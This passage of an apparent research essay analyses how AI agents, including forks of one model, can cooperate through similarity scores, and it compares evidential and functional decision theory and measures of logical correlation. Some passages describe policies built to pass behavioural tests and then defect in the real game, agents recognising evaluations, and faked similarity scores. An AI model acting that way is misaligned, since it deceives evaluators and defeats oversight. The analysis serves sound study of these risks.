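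Language models can also play games of this kind by writing the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged when models did this.

### A score in place of the code

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes three obstacles to cooperation through shared code. Agents can seldom inspect each other completely. Full inspection also allows so many equilibria that players may not settle on the same one. Finally, a neural network would have to take as input another network at least as large as itself, although most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. The paper instead proposes giving each agent a single number that measures how differently the two agents decide.

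In this difference meta game, two people or organisations, called principals, each submit a policy to play on their behalf. A difference function compares the two policies and gives each one a number, which is lower for more similar policies and may contain random error. Each policy then turns its number into an action, and the principals receive the payoffs of an ordinary one-shot game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the partner *G* points (2 in the standard table).

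The simplest policies cooperate if the number they receive is at most a threshold θ and defect otherwise. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus an error drawn separately for each policy, uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The policy with threshold 1/2 then cooperates when its error is at most 1/4, which happens 25% of the time. The policy with threshold 3/4 cooperates when its error is at most 1/2, which happens 50% of the time.

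If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, so neither policy ever receives a number above 1 and both always cooperate. A principal who wants to defect a little more can lower its threshold by a small amount δ. This widens the gap to δ, which raises the numbers both policies receive by δ. The principal's own policy now cooperates only if δ plus the error is at most 1 − δ, so it defects with probability 2δ. The partner's threshold is still 1, so the partner's policy defects with probability δ.

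The principal saves one point whenever its own policy defects and loses *G* points whenever the partner's does. By lowering the threshold, it therefore gains 2δ and loses *G*δ. With *G* = 3 and δ = 0.1, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.3. Lowering the threshold leaves the principal worse off whenever *G* exceeds 2. In the standard table, where *G* is exactly 2, it breaks even. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the principal's own policy still cooperates every time and the wider gap makes the partner defect more often.

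This condition is the same as the one for an agent that follows EDT. When the principal lowers its threshold, its partner's probability of cooperating falls half as much as its own, which corresponds to a dependence coefficient of 1/2. Cooperating is the better choice when this coefficient exceeds the cooperation threshold of 1/*G*. Here, though, the principal's choice of policy causes the change in the partner's behaviour.

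Full cooperation is one of many equilibria in this example. When *G* is at least 2, two policies that share any threshold between 0 and 1 are also in equilibrium, and each cooperates with a probability equal to that threshold. Two policies that always defect remain an equilibrium.

Larger errors don't make cooperation harder in this model, because principals can raise their thresholds in proportion and get the same payoffs. The shape of the error distribution matters more. If errors can be arbitrarily large, as with a normal distribution, full cooperation is not an equilibrium, because only a policy that cooperated with everyone would cooperate every time. For *G* = 2 and errors with a single most likely value, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the common threshold cannot exceed that value. With normally distributed errors, each policy therefore cooperates at most half the time.

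### Which outcomes a score can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. It applies to any two-player game in which the principals may submit at least all threshold policies, including ones that randomise. In such a game, an outcome can arise in an equilibrium under some difference function if and only if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

In one direction, a principal can always submit a policy that ignores the score and guarantees its minimax payoff, so no equilibrium gives it less. For the other direction, take any outcome that meets the condition, and give each principal a policy that plays its part in that outcome if the score is at most 1/2 and otherwise holds the partner to its minimax payoff. A difference function with only two values is then enough. It returns 0 for exactly this pair of policies and 1 for any other pair, so anyone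 who deviates triggers the punishment and nobody gains by deviating.

The difference function in this proof can support the lopsided outcome that gives the players 4/3 and 7/3, but only by returning 0 for two different policies and 1 for a policy paired with its own copy. Few people would call that a measure of similarity, so a second theorem restricts the difference function and the game.

The game must be symmetric, and each action must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here meets this condition because its cost and gift are constant. The difference function must meet three conditions:

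- It treats the two policies and the two observers alike.
- No partner gets lower numbers from a policy than the policy's own copy does.
- A principal can make its policy look as different as possible from its partner's and still have it play any strategy, so a high number carries no information about how the policy will act.

Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. If there is such an equilibrium, its payoffs are unique, and neither player does better in any other equilibrium.

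The proof starts by showing that, in equilibrium, policies are at least as generous when they receive low numbers as when they receive high ones. Otherwise the partner could do better by looking as different as possible. Now suppose one principal gets less than the other. If the richer principal's policy keeps more for itself, the poorer one can usually gain by submitting a copy of that policy. The copy receives at least as much generosity as the poorer principal's old policy did and keeps as much for itself as the original does, so the first pair of policies was not an equilibrium. If the poorer principal instead gets less because its policy gives more away, two copies of that policy normally form another equilibrium, which is better for the poorer principal and no worse for the richer one.

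Oesterheld and colleagues use counterexamples to show why the conditions are needed. In one game, players who cooperate also face a version of Chicken, so similarity can stop them defecting without settling who gives way. In another, one player sometimes receives a high number even when the policies are copies. That player's policy then occasionally defects against a partner that is still cooperating, so the player with the worse information gets the higher payoff. If high numbers can carry information, a principal can submit a policy that is especially harsh towards similar partners and force the other principal to choose a submissive one.

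The uniqueness theorem removes much of the uncertainty about which cooperative outcome to aim for. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so principals who learn by trial and error could end up there.

### Learning to use the score

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network took in ten numbers and the difference score, and returned three numbers. The difference score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of sample inputs, plus an error of up to 0.1. Two fixed formulas defined perfect cooperation and perfect defection, and payoffs depended on how close the networks' outputs came to each. With *G* = 5, each player got −1 if both cooperated perfectly and −5 if both defected perfectly.

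The networks took turns adjusting their weights, each to raise its own payoff against the current version of the other. When they started from random weights, they generally ended in mutual defection. In all 26 such runs, at least one network finished with a payoff below −5, and the average payoff was −5.257.

This failure occurs because cooperating only with similar partners is beneficial if the partner already does the same, but defection is better against a partner that ignores the similarity score or uses it arbitrarily. The first network to cooperate conditionally therefore gains nothing. A random network is also very unlikely to arrive at the formula for cooperation by chance.

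The researchers then added a short pretraining stage. Each network practised against an exact copy of itself, with no error in the score, and against randomly generated networks. It learned to cooperate with the copy and defect against the random networks. In all 28 runs, this produced a policy that cooperated at low scores and moved gradually towards defection as the score rose.

When the pretrained networks then took turns training against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as expected from the uniqueness theorem. To check whether these outcomes were equilibria, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network in the successful runs. In all but one of those runs, no change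 improved a network's payoff.

Cooperation was almost complete after pretraining, but the networks quickly unlearned part of it. Practice against random networks may also prepare a network poorly for a partner that has learned to exploit others, and Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that it can produce a policy that cooperates too readily with dissimilar partners. They also tried a learning method in which each network accounts for how its partner will learn. This sometimes produced cooperation without pretraining, but success could depend on the random starting weights. In the setting that produced one of the clearest successes, the other four sets of starting weights produced no significant cooperation.

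The results show that ordinary training can keep some cooperation going once it has started, even when each network learns only to raise its own payoff. But these networks had fewer than 9,000 parameters, so the results provide little evidence about how easily a large model would learn the same behaviour.

### Why a causal reasoner can accept the result

A causal decision theorist defects against a twin because the twin's choice doesn't depend causally on the agent's. In the difference meta game, the partner's action does depend causally on the principal's choice of policy, because that choice helps determine the score the partner's policy responds to. A principal who submits a policy that defects more often will cause the partner to defect more often too, which changes the principal's payoff. Lewis's argument for defecting holds the partner's action fixed, so it doesn't apply here.

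The equilibria of the meta game are therefore ordinary Nash equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues say that they analyse the problem from the principals' perspective to avoid the philosophical issues that arise from the agent's perspective. Their results show when it is worth having a policy that cooperates with similar partners, but not that a causal reasoner should cooperate if it has already received a low number and can still choose freely. By then the partner's number is also fixed, and defecting earns one more point.

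Causal theorists make the same distinction between a disposition worth acquiring and the act it leads to. The meta game avoids a conflict between the two because the policy is fixed once submitted.

### Forks that are already running

Unlike the principals, a fork in the middle of a task has not submitted a program. If it learns that last week's tests found it very similar to its partner, its present choice can't change those tests or the partner's response to them, so a causal reasoner should defect just as it would against a twin. An agent that follows EDT may cooperate because it treats the score as evidence about how the partner will choose, but this relies on the disputed evidential argument, which the principals never needed.

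The causal argument can still apply to whoever shaped the forks' behaviour before they were measured. An operator who writes an agent's instructions before the measurement is in much the same position as a principal. So is a fork that can write notes to its later memory, if those notes will affect both a future score and how it plays when a partner sees that score. A developer whose model runs on both sides, however, has chosen both agents' weights. It has no opposing principal, and could train the forks to cooperate with each other if it wanted to.

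A fork might also be unable to tell whether it is playing the real game or taking the test that will determine its score. If it is taking the test, its choice will affect what its partner sees and does later. Even a causal reasoner then has some reason to cooperate, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely it thinks it is to be taking the test. The reason disappears once the fork learns that the test is over.

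### Who could supply a credible score

In the meta game, everyone knows the difference function, and the score depends on the submitted policies. Real agents would need a reason to believe this. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator who wants agents to cooperate might provide the score, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code base.

A mediator that wants cooperation has a motive to exaggerate similarity. But if it reports the same high similarity for every pair of policies, the score contains no information about them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a constant score leaves only the equilibria of the original game, so principals who know what the mediator is doing will submit policies that defect.

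Evidence of a common origin can fail for a similar reason. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about their partners, and ask when a player can change what its program does without changing what the partner sees. If both players can always switch to any action this way, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are the ordinary equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who secretly switches from cooperation to defection keeps the partner's cooperation and gains a point, because the partner's program can respond only to what it sees, so both players defect in these equilibria.

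This result matters for forks of one model that take instructions from opposing operators. Suppose each agent knows only that the other has the same weights. Either operator can tell its agent to defect, and the weights will still match. So if the agents reliably follow instructions, the shared weights give neither operator a causal reason to order cooperation. A useful similarity score would have to cover the weights, the instructions, and anything else in the context that could change the decision.

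Behavioural tests come closer to measuring the decision itself, but a policy can be built to pass them. Its designer could train it to match the partner's answers on every test question and defect in the real game, or, more simply, copy the partner's policy and add one exception. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a partner who sees only a program's behaviour on a set of test inputs cannot detect what it does on other inputs. Testing can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to the worry that AI systems may recognise when they are being evaluated.

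A similarity score can support cooperation even if players can sometimes fake it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant in which players try to force the reported difference down to zero and sometimes succeed. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability *m*, and that a principal submits a policy that always defects, while the partner cooperates when the reported difference is low. The principal gets *G* + 1 if the attempt succeeds and 1 if it fails, or 1 + *Gm* on average, while two honest cooperators would get *G* each. Cheating is therefore better than honest cooperation when the chance that it fails is below 1/*G*. To prevent this, attempts must fail at least half the time in the standard table, but only one time in ten when *G* is 10. The cooperation thresholds for agents that follow EDT have the same values, because both measure how much less often the partner must cooperate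 with a defector.

Visible labels provide no such protection. Suppose each principal chooses a number from 1 to 100 as a tag and a policy that can respond to the partner's tag. Policies that cooperate with matching tags are not an equilibrium, since a principal can keep the tag and switch to a policy that defects. Oesterheld and colleagues note that simulated populations still sometimes maintain some cooperation through tags. Groups with a cooperative tag grow until defectors with the same tag invade them, and by then another cooperative tag may have appeared. However, this process gives two particular agents no reason to trust a matching tag.

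The agents must also be able to check who produced the score and what it measures. Kundu and colleagues, who showed similarity scores to language models in experiments, warn that people could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores, and advise against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

When nobody can provide a trustworthy score, agents may do better with commitments that don't depend on similarity. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* proposes a software wrapper that makes an agent's declared intention binding, and checks the wrapper's formal properties in Lean. All the agents have to act through the wrapper, but they don't need to read each other's code.

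## Whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees

An agent that follows EDT needs only an estimate of *b*, which it can compare with the cooperation threshold. An agent that follows FDT needs to know what would change if its decision function returned a different output. The definition of subjunctive dependence covers things that would change and things that would not, but not things that would partly change. It therefore doesn't cover most forks, since they seldom compute exactly the same thing.

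### Fixing the output of a function

In the twin case, the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares give for cooperating has four premises:

1. The agent's choice is the output of a fixed mathematical function, applied to what the agent believes and wants.
2. To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that this function returns that option, wherever anything computes it.
3. Everything that subjunctively depends on the function's output changes with it, including the behaviour of any other system that computes the same function.
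4. Everything else stays the same.

Subjunctive dependence is yes-or-no, because two systems either compute the same function or they don't, but the theory allows for errors. Suppose the twin runs the agent's function on a faulty computer that reverses one output in ten. The twin then cooperates 90% of the time if the function returns "cooperate" and 10% of the time if it returns "defect", so *b* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this kind of weaker interdependence with imperfect predictors. But a fork isn't trying to compute its sibling's choice, so if one cooperates where the other defects, neither has made an error.

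Suppose an agent sees that its hat is blue, and its copy sees that its own is red. They compute the same function on different inputs, and the function's outputs for the two inputs are separate mathematical facts. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem may hold fixed the output for another. If it may, the difference in hat color removes the dependence. If it may not, FDT has to specify how far the change spreads, and it may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

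Sometimes the agent can prove that hat colour doesn't matter. If its reasoning never uses the colour, it can take a full record of the reasoning that leads it to cooperate, replace "blue" with "red" throughout, and get a valid record for its copy. So if the agent cooperates in a blue hat, its copy cooperates in a red one. Such a proof is rarely possible for language models, because every word in the context slightly affects the calculation, even if a word like "blue" almost never changes the answer.

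Suppose instead that the copy has no hat but has a long record of partners who broke their promises. Under the definition, there are still two inputs and two outputs. But the hat seems to leave the link almost intact, while the record may well weaken it a great deal, and a yes-or-no relation cannot express that difference.

A stranger might also agree with the agent by accident. For example, a program might cooperate only because a bug makes it pick the first option on any list. It would still pick the first option if the agent defected, so FDT rightly implies that its choice doesn't depend on the agent's. But this result requires comparing the two programs over many inputs. On this one input they return the same output, so if FDT defines their functions by this input alone, the functions are identical and every accidental agreement counts as dependence. If FDT instead defines functions over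 every possible context, two separately trained models will almost never compute the same function.

### Which function a machine computes

The definition also assumes there is a fact about which function a machine computes. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill holds that nothing in the machines settles which description is right. He thinks any account of when two functions are similar would face the same problem, so relaxing "same" to "similar" would not help.

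On most accounts of computation, one physical process carries out many computations at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision function under some interpretation, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changes with its choice.

One comment on MacAskill's critique replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a rule for translating outputs turns one into the other, and that the theory needs nothing more. This seems right for differences in notation, because payoffs depend on what the agents do. A fork that reasons in English can work out its payoffs against a sibling that outputs "coopérer". It could even use a translation that reliably paired its own cooperation with its sibling's defection, and would then expect 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

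Translation does not solve the problem about the economy, because a translation chosen freely enough after the event can match almost any two processes. A defender of FDT could require that someone be able to find the translation before the choice and check it on other cases. Nobody has such a translation between a brain and the economy. But under this requirement, whether two systems are dependent is partly a matter of what that person can find and check.

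Demski accepts something like this in his replies to MacAskill. He suggests that logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a program's output were different, may be subjective, as Bayesians take probabilities to be. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less, and that a successful account would have to exclude cases like the economy.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice jumps implausibly. In his series of Newcomb problems, a simple physical process that correlates with the agent's choice becomes, step by step, more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one. Demski answers that any theory that recommends the option with the highest expected value will switch abruptly when two values cross. That is true, but in ordinary cases the values approach each other gradually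 before they cross. In MacAskill's series, they can do so only if the subjunctive dependence strengthens gradually or the agent gradually becomes more confident that it exists, so Demski's answer works only for a version of FDT that allows such degrees.

Schwarz objects that FDT requires the agent to suppose something impossible, which Kocurek also treats as a problem for FDT in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply both that the twin cooperates and that it defects. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, which is possible. That would avoid the contradiction, but the agent would still have to decide whether its fork is the same kind of agent.

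### Twins that approximate the same theory

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* applies the yes-or-no reading to agents with limited computing power. Such agents cannot follow FDT exactly, so they approximate it with random sampling, rules of thumb and other shortcuts, and two agents will probably take different shortcuts. The post represents this in a diagram with arrows from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation and from each approximation to that agent's act, but no arrow between the two approximations.

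An agent in this diagram controls only the output of its own approximation. If it supposes that this output changes, its partner is still as likely to cooperate as before, so defecting is better by one point, as under CDT. Soares and Levinstein's argument for cooperating with a twin that runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm therefore fails, unless someone can explain why an approximation is close enough.

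Conditional probabilities give a different result for the same diagram. Suppose the agent thinks that the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each approximation independently follows the recommendation 90% of the time. The agent's cooperation is evidence about the recommendation, and so about what its partner will do. If the agent cooperates, its partner cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the probability is 0.18. The difference, *b*, is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 1/2 in the standard table, so the agent should cooperate. If each approximation follows the recommendation only 80% of the time, *b* falls to 0.36 and the agent should defect. With conditional probabilities, the link weakens gradually as the approximations get worse, while on the other method any difference between them removes it.

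The post therefore prefers a version of FDT that uses conditional probabilities in place of counterfactuals. It assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent, and grants that each theory is correct by its own standard. Someone who shares Lewis's view would reject that assumption. The post also accepts that conditional probabilities don't guarantee cooperation. Two closely correlated agents may both reason too poorly to notice the correlation, and agents that developed from different initial principles may be only weakly correlated.

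One possible reply is that the two agents might be using the same approximation, in which case each does control the other's output. According to the post, there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the chance of this is too small to matter. That is plausible for agents from rival developers, but less so for forks, which inherit their shortcuts from the same weights. Even a small chance would be enough in the million-dollar version of the game, where the threshold is 1/1,000.

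Another reply is that agents may follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma and approximate it only in harder ones. According to the post, both agents would then have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. This requirement arises because the post treats a decision theory as one enormous statement that lists what to do in every situation, so two lists that differ in one entry are different statements. But an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma needs only the entry for that game. The post discusses splitting the list into single entries, but expresses doubt that real agents could describe situations finely enough to split it in the same way.

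A commenter on the post questions the diagram itself. The commenter regards such diagrams as practical models of what happens when someone makes a decision, and thinks different agents may draw them differently. If so, nobody has to represent two nearly identical methods as separate. This seems the best reply, because the link was fragile only in the way the post drew the diagram. But it gives agents no rule for when to treat two methods as one, and it makes the dependence relative to whoever draws the diagram.

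The diagram also changes when one agent's method derives from the other's. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the large model's outputs help to determine the small model's. If the large model's output were different, the small model's would be too, but not the other way around. Each model's choice would still be evidence about the other's, because conditioning on either one changes the probability of the other.

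### Three ways to make dependence partial

An agent can express degrees of dependence through its uncertainty about what programs will output. Until it finishes reasoning, it doesn't know what its own program or its partner's will return, although logic already determines both. It can assign probabilities to the possible outputs and ask how much learning one output would change its probabilities for the other. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Demski points to logical induction, a method of assigning reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, as significant progress. But he says that it has so far produced only a conditional probability, which is closer in spirit to EDT than to the counterfactuals FDT requires. An agent that uses this probability can assign a degree of dependence to every pair of programs,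 but it loses FDT's principled distinction between a twin and a smoking lesion.

A different approach keeps the dependence complete but limits it to part of the computation. On this view, two forks consult a shared routine, and each follows the routine's output unless something in its own context overrides it. Neither fork ever controls the other. If the routine's output were different, both forks would act differently whenever they follow it, and nothing else would change.

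Suppose that each fork independently follows the shared routine 40% of the time. If the routine's answer changes from "defect" to "cooperate", one fork's payoff in the standard table changes as follows.

| Who follows the routine | Probability | Change in the fork's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both forks | 16% | +1 |
| Only this fork | 24% | −1 |
| Only its partner | 24% | +2 |
| Neither | 36% | 0 |

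The average change is 0.16 − 0.24 + 0.48 = +0.4, so the routine should return "cooperate". This holds however rarely the forks follow the routine, provided both follow it equally often. But a fork that knows it is following the routine can rule out the last two rows. It then has a 40% chance of gaining a point and a 60% chance of losing one, so it should defect. The advice depends on whether the question is what the shared routine should return or what a fork should do once it knows it is following the routine. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, as in the version of FDT that its creators prefer, would ask the first question.

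Demski raises a similar idea when discussing another objection. MacAskill points out that a predictor might simply know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, without modelling anyone's reasoning. Demski imagines that a tenth of Scots make their choice because of a fairy tale they read as children. If one of them chose differently, the others who had read it might too, although the group might be too small to affect the prediction. The shared part is the tale's influence. Finding the shared part of two neural networks would be much harder, because networks lack the named subroutines of ordinary programs and the context can affect every step.

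The remaining option is to keep subjunctive dependence as a yes-or-no relation and let the agent be unsure whether it holds. Suppose the two agents run the same function on the same input with probability *s*, and otherwise the partner's choice doesn't depend on the agent's. Then *b* equals *s*, and the usual thresholds apply. This keeps everything distinctive about FDT, and it suits a fork that doesn't know whether its developer has updated its sibling. It doesn't help a fork that knows exactly how its sibling differs, because on a strict reading any known difference makes *s* zero.

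The three approaches give different verdicts on the earlier test cases, assuming the agent knows how its partner differs from it.

| Partner | Conditional probability | Shared part | Chance of the same function and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with a different hat | *b* close to 1 | Almost the whole computation | 0 if the colour counts as input, otherwise 1 |
| Copy with a record of broken promises | *b* somewhere between 0 and 1 | Only the steps that the record doesn't affect | 0 |
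| Stranger who agrees by accident | *b* of 0 | None | 0 |

Conditional probability is the only one of the three that gives a usable number without requiring a decision about how to divide up the computation or what counts as input, so it is the most practical choice for forks. However, the number can change as the agent learns about itself.

### When a choice stops being news

If one fact is evidence for another only by way of a third, someone who knows the third learns nothing more about the second from the first. The third fact then screens off the first. The tickle defence of EDT uses this idea to explain why an evidential reasoner may smoke in the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, an agent that notices the urge already has that evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the defence yields a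 version of EDT that smokes, but the same version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It might also defect against a twin.

The example of the two approximations shows how this could happen. If the agent becomes certain that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, its partner will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so *b* is zero. Even at 99% confidence, *b* falls from 0.64 to about 0.07. The agent has a good evidential reason to cooperate while it is unsure what the ideal theory recommends, but loses that reason when it learns that the theory recommends cooperation.

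The same thing happens when copies of a language model choose by separate random draws. If a model thinks it is equally likely to have a policy that cooperates 90% of the time or one that cooperates 10% of the time, it can treat its own choice as evidence about another copy's choice, with a *b* of 0.64, until it learns which policy it has.

Exact deterministic copies are different, because it is possible to know a program and its input without knowing its output. Someone who knows that two calculators are about to multiply the same two large numbers can still learn what one will show by looking at the other. Similarly, an agent that knows its weights, context and present inclinations can still learn about its copy's choice from its own final choice, as long as it has some reasoning left to do, because the copy has the same inclinations and will do the same reasoning.

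This suggests why screening off might work for the lesion but not for the twin, which is the result a defender of conditional probabilities needs. The lesion plays no part in what the agent does after noticing the urge, whereas the twin goes through the same final steps as the agent. An evidential reasoner can therefore draw much of FDT's distinction between the two cases without counterfactuals, but only for partners that share those final steps.

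How much a fork's choice indicates about its sibling depends on where the fork's inclination comes from. If a fork is inclined to defect because it has read a record of broken promises, a sibling without that record may have no such inclination, so the fork's choice is little evidence of what the sibling will do. If the fork has nothing unusual in its context and is inclined to cooperate, the inclination probably comes from the shared training and is already evidence that its sibling has it too. The fork's choice adds to that evidence only if the forks also share the way they act on their inclinations and the fork doesn't yet know which choice this will lead to.

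Information about timing can have a similar effect. Suppose one fork learns from a message that its sibling has already chosen, but not what it chose. The message alone doesn't remove the correlation, since a choice can be evidence about an earlier event as easily as a later one. But if the fork reasons from the message that its sibling's choice is settled and it might as well defect, it is responding to information its sibling didn't receive, so its choice is much weaker evidence of what its sibling chose.

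### Whose uncertainty the degree measures

Two deterministic programs with given inputs either both cooperate or they don't, so intermediate values of *b* describe someone's uncertainty about them. An engineer who has already run both forks knows what each will do and can learn nothing about one from the other. An operator who knows only that the forks share their weights may reasonably think their choices are strongly correlated. A fork may know a great deal about itself, but it cannot know its own choice until it has made it.

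Two forks can also disagree about how strongly they are linked without either making a mistake. Suppose one has seen a list of the updates its sibling received, while the sibling knows only that they started from the same state. The first might put *b* at 0.3 and defect, while the second puts it at 0.7 and cooperates. The formulas for *b*-similarity equilibria don't cover this case because they assign the same *b* to both players.

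An engineer's estimate is therefore useful to a fork only if it still holds given what the fork knows about its own context and inclinations. A test might show that two forks nearly always agree across a thousand varied games, mainly because some games obviously favour cooperation and others defection. A fork that can see which game it is playing already knows which choice that game favours, so it needs to know how closely the two forks' choices are linked within that game. Any numerical measure of this link must be defined relative to what its user knows, as must any belief an agent forms about others by predicting itself.

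## Measuring how strongly two programs' choices are linked

An agent might use measures that compare two programs' steps, shared information, or choices to help estimate *b*. Four partners are useful for testing these measures because it is fairly clear what value a good measure should give for each.

- A near copy runs the agent's code in a slightly different context. It almost always chooses as the agent does, so *b* is close to 1, although now and then its choice flips.
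- An accidental agreer makes the same choice as the agent for an unrelated reason, so *b* is 0.
- An unconditional defector always defects. Two of them always match, but anyone who has read one of the programs already knows its choice, and learns nothing about it from seeing the other's.
- A contrarian runs the agent's code and then does the opposite, so *b* is −1.

### Comparing the steps of two computations

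The functional argument for cooperating with a twin is that the twin goes through the same reasoning. This suggests comparing execution traces, the records of every state a program passes through as it runs. For a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes bits on a tape, each state is the string of bits on the tape. Let *o*₁ and *o*₂ be the final tapes of two programs, which count as their outputs, let *l*₁ and *l*₂ be the number of steps they take, and let *t*₁[*i*] and *t*₂[*i*] be their tapes after step *i*. A simple distance between the programs is

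*D* = d(*o*₁, *o*₂) + 1 − exp(−Σ γᵏ · d(*t*₁[*l*₁ − *k*], *t*₂[*l*₂ − *k*])),

where d counts the positions at which two strings differ. The sum starts at the last step before the output (*k* = 1) and works backwards until the shorter run is used up. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives earlier states less weight. Identical programs have a distance of 0, and a lower distance is supposed to indicate a stronger logical correlation.

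Suppose γ is 1/2 and the agent's tape reads 110, then 101, then 001, where a last digit of 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect". An accidental agreer whose tape reads 001, then 010, then 001 differs from the agent in all three positions at each of the first two steps. The sum is 3/2 + 3/4 = 2.25, and the distance is 0 + 1 − exp(−2.25) ≈ 0.89.

| Partner | Earlier states | Output | Distance | *b* |
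|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy, same choice | 111, 101 | 001 | 0.22 | Close to 1 |
| Accidental agreer | 001, 010 | 001 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Contrarian | 110, 101 | 000 | 1.00 | −1 |
| Near copy, choice flips | 111, 101 | 000 | 1.22 | Close to 1 |
| Unrelated program that defects | 001, 010 | 000 | 1.89 | 0 |

The formula places a program that agrees with the agent by accident closer to it than a near copy that chooses differently. This is true whatever the traces are, because the trace term is always below 1, while a single differing output bit adds 1. The formula therefore sorts partners mainly by what they did on one occasion, which an agent in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't know yet.

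Giving the traces more weight would change that order, but it wouldn't help with the contrarian. Distance is smallest for identical programs and grows as they differ, and no point on the scale represents "no link". In the table, the contrarian, whose *b* is −1, falls between two partners whose *b* is 0. Two unconditional defectors with the same code have a distance of 0, the same as twins that have a real decision to make.

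The distance also depends on how each program arranges its data, so a program that did exactly the agent's calculation on a mirrored tape would look very different from the agent. A more elaborate version compares what each cell of the tape does instead of what it contains. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. A member's Shapley value is the difference it makes when it joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. The members are tape cells, and a cell joins by flipping its bit. For each step, this gives a list of how much each cell contributes to changing the final choice. One program's cells are then rearranged in the single order that makes the two programs' lists match best. The distance is a term below 1 that grows with the mean squared difference between the lists, plus 1 if the programs' choices differ.

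Suppose an agent cooperates only if two cells both contain 1, and both currently do. Flipping either cell first changes the choice to defection, and flipping the other then has no effect. Each cell is flipped first in half of the orders, so each has a value of −1/2. When this is the only step compared, the distances are as follows.

| Partner | Values of the two cells | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | −1/2, −1/2 | 0 |
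| Program that always cooperates | 0, 0 | 0.22 |
| Program that always defects | 0, 0 | 1.22 |
| Same program, with 0 in the first cell | 1/2, −1/2 | 1.39 |
| Contrarian | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.63 |

The program that always cooperates agrees with the agent by accident, yet it is again the closest to the agent after the exact copy. The fork in the fourth row runs the agent's own code in a context that changed one cell, but it is farther from the agent than a program that defects without reading anything. The contrarian's values are the agent's with the signs reversed, so the lists show that it does the opposite, but squaring the differences discards that information.

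The Shapley version also has practical problems. It treats two programs as different if they do the same two halves of a calculation in opposite orders. Computing exact values for *n* cells requires running the program from every combination of flips, which is more than a billion runs per step for 30 cells. A language model has vastly more than 30 internal values.

Programmers face a related problem when they search for duplicated code. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) describes increasingly strict tests for whether two programs are the same: they give the same outputs, compile to the same instructions, have the same grammatical structure, or have the same text. No general procedure can decide the first test for arbitrary programs with infinitely many possible inputs, but for a finite set of inputs one can run both programs and compare their outputs.

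One of their examples is a pair of programs that agree by accident. The first searches for whole numbers *n* and *x* such that 2ⁿ − 7 = *x*², and returns the largest *x* it finds, which is 181. The second simply returns 181. They agree on every input, but if someone changes the 7 to 15, the first program returns 7 and the second still returns 181. So two programs can agree on every behavioural test when unmodified, even though neither's output depends on the other's reasoning.

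Sohail and Ali's measure compares programs by whether their outputs match, how their memory use and running time grow with larger inputs, and which basic operations they use. It grouped sorting programs by type with 79.1% accuracy. Telling sorting methods apart helps find copied code, but two decision programs could use the same method and still make opposite choices.

### Learning one output from another

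*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) starts from a predictor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations it hasn't run. To measure how informative computation X is about computation Y, one adds X's output to the predictor's list of known outputs and sees how much its probabilities for Y's output change. The dependence coefficient is a version of this measure, with the agent's choice as X and its partner's choice as Y.

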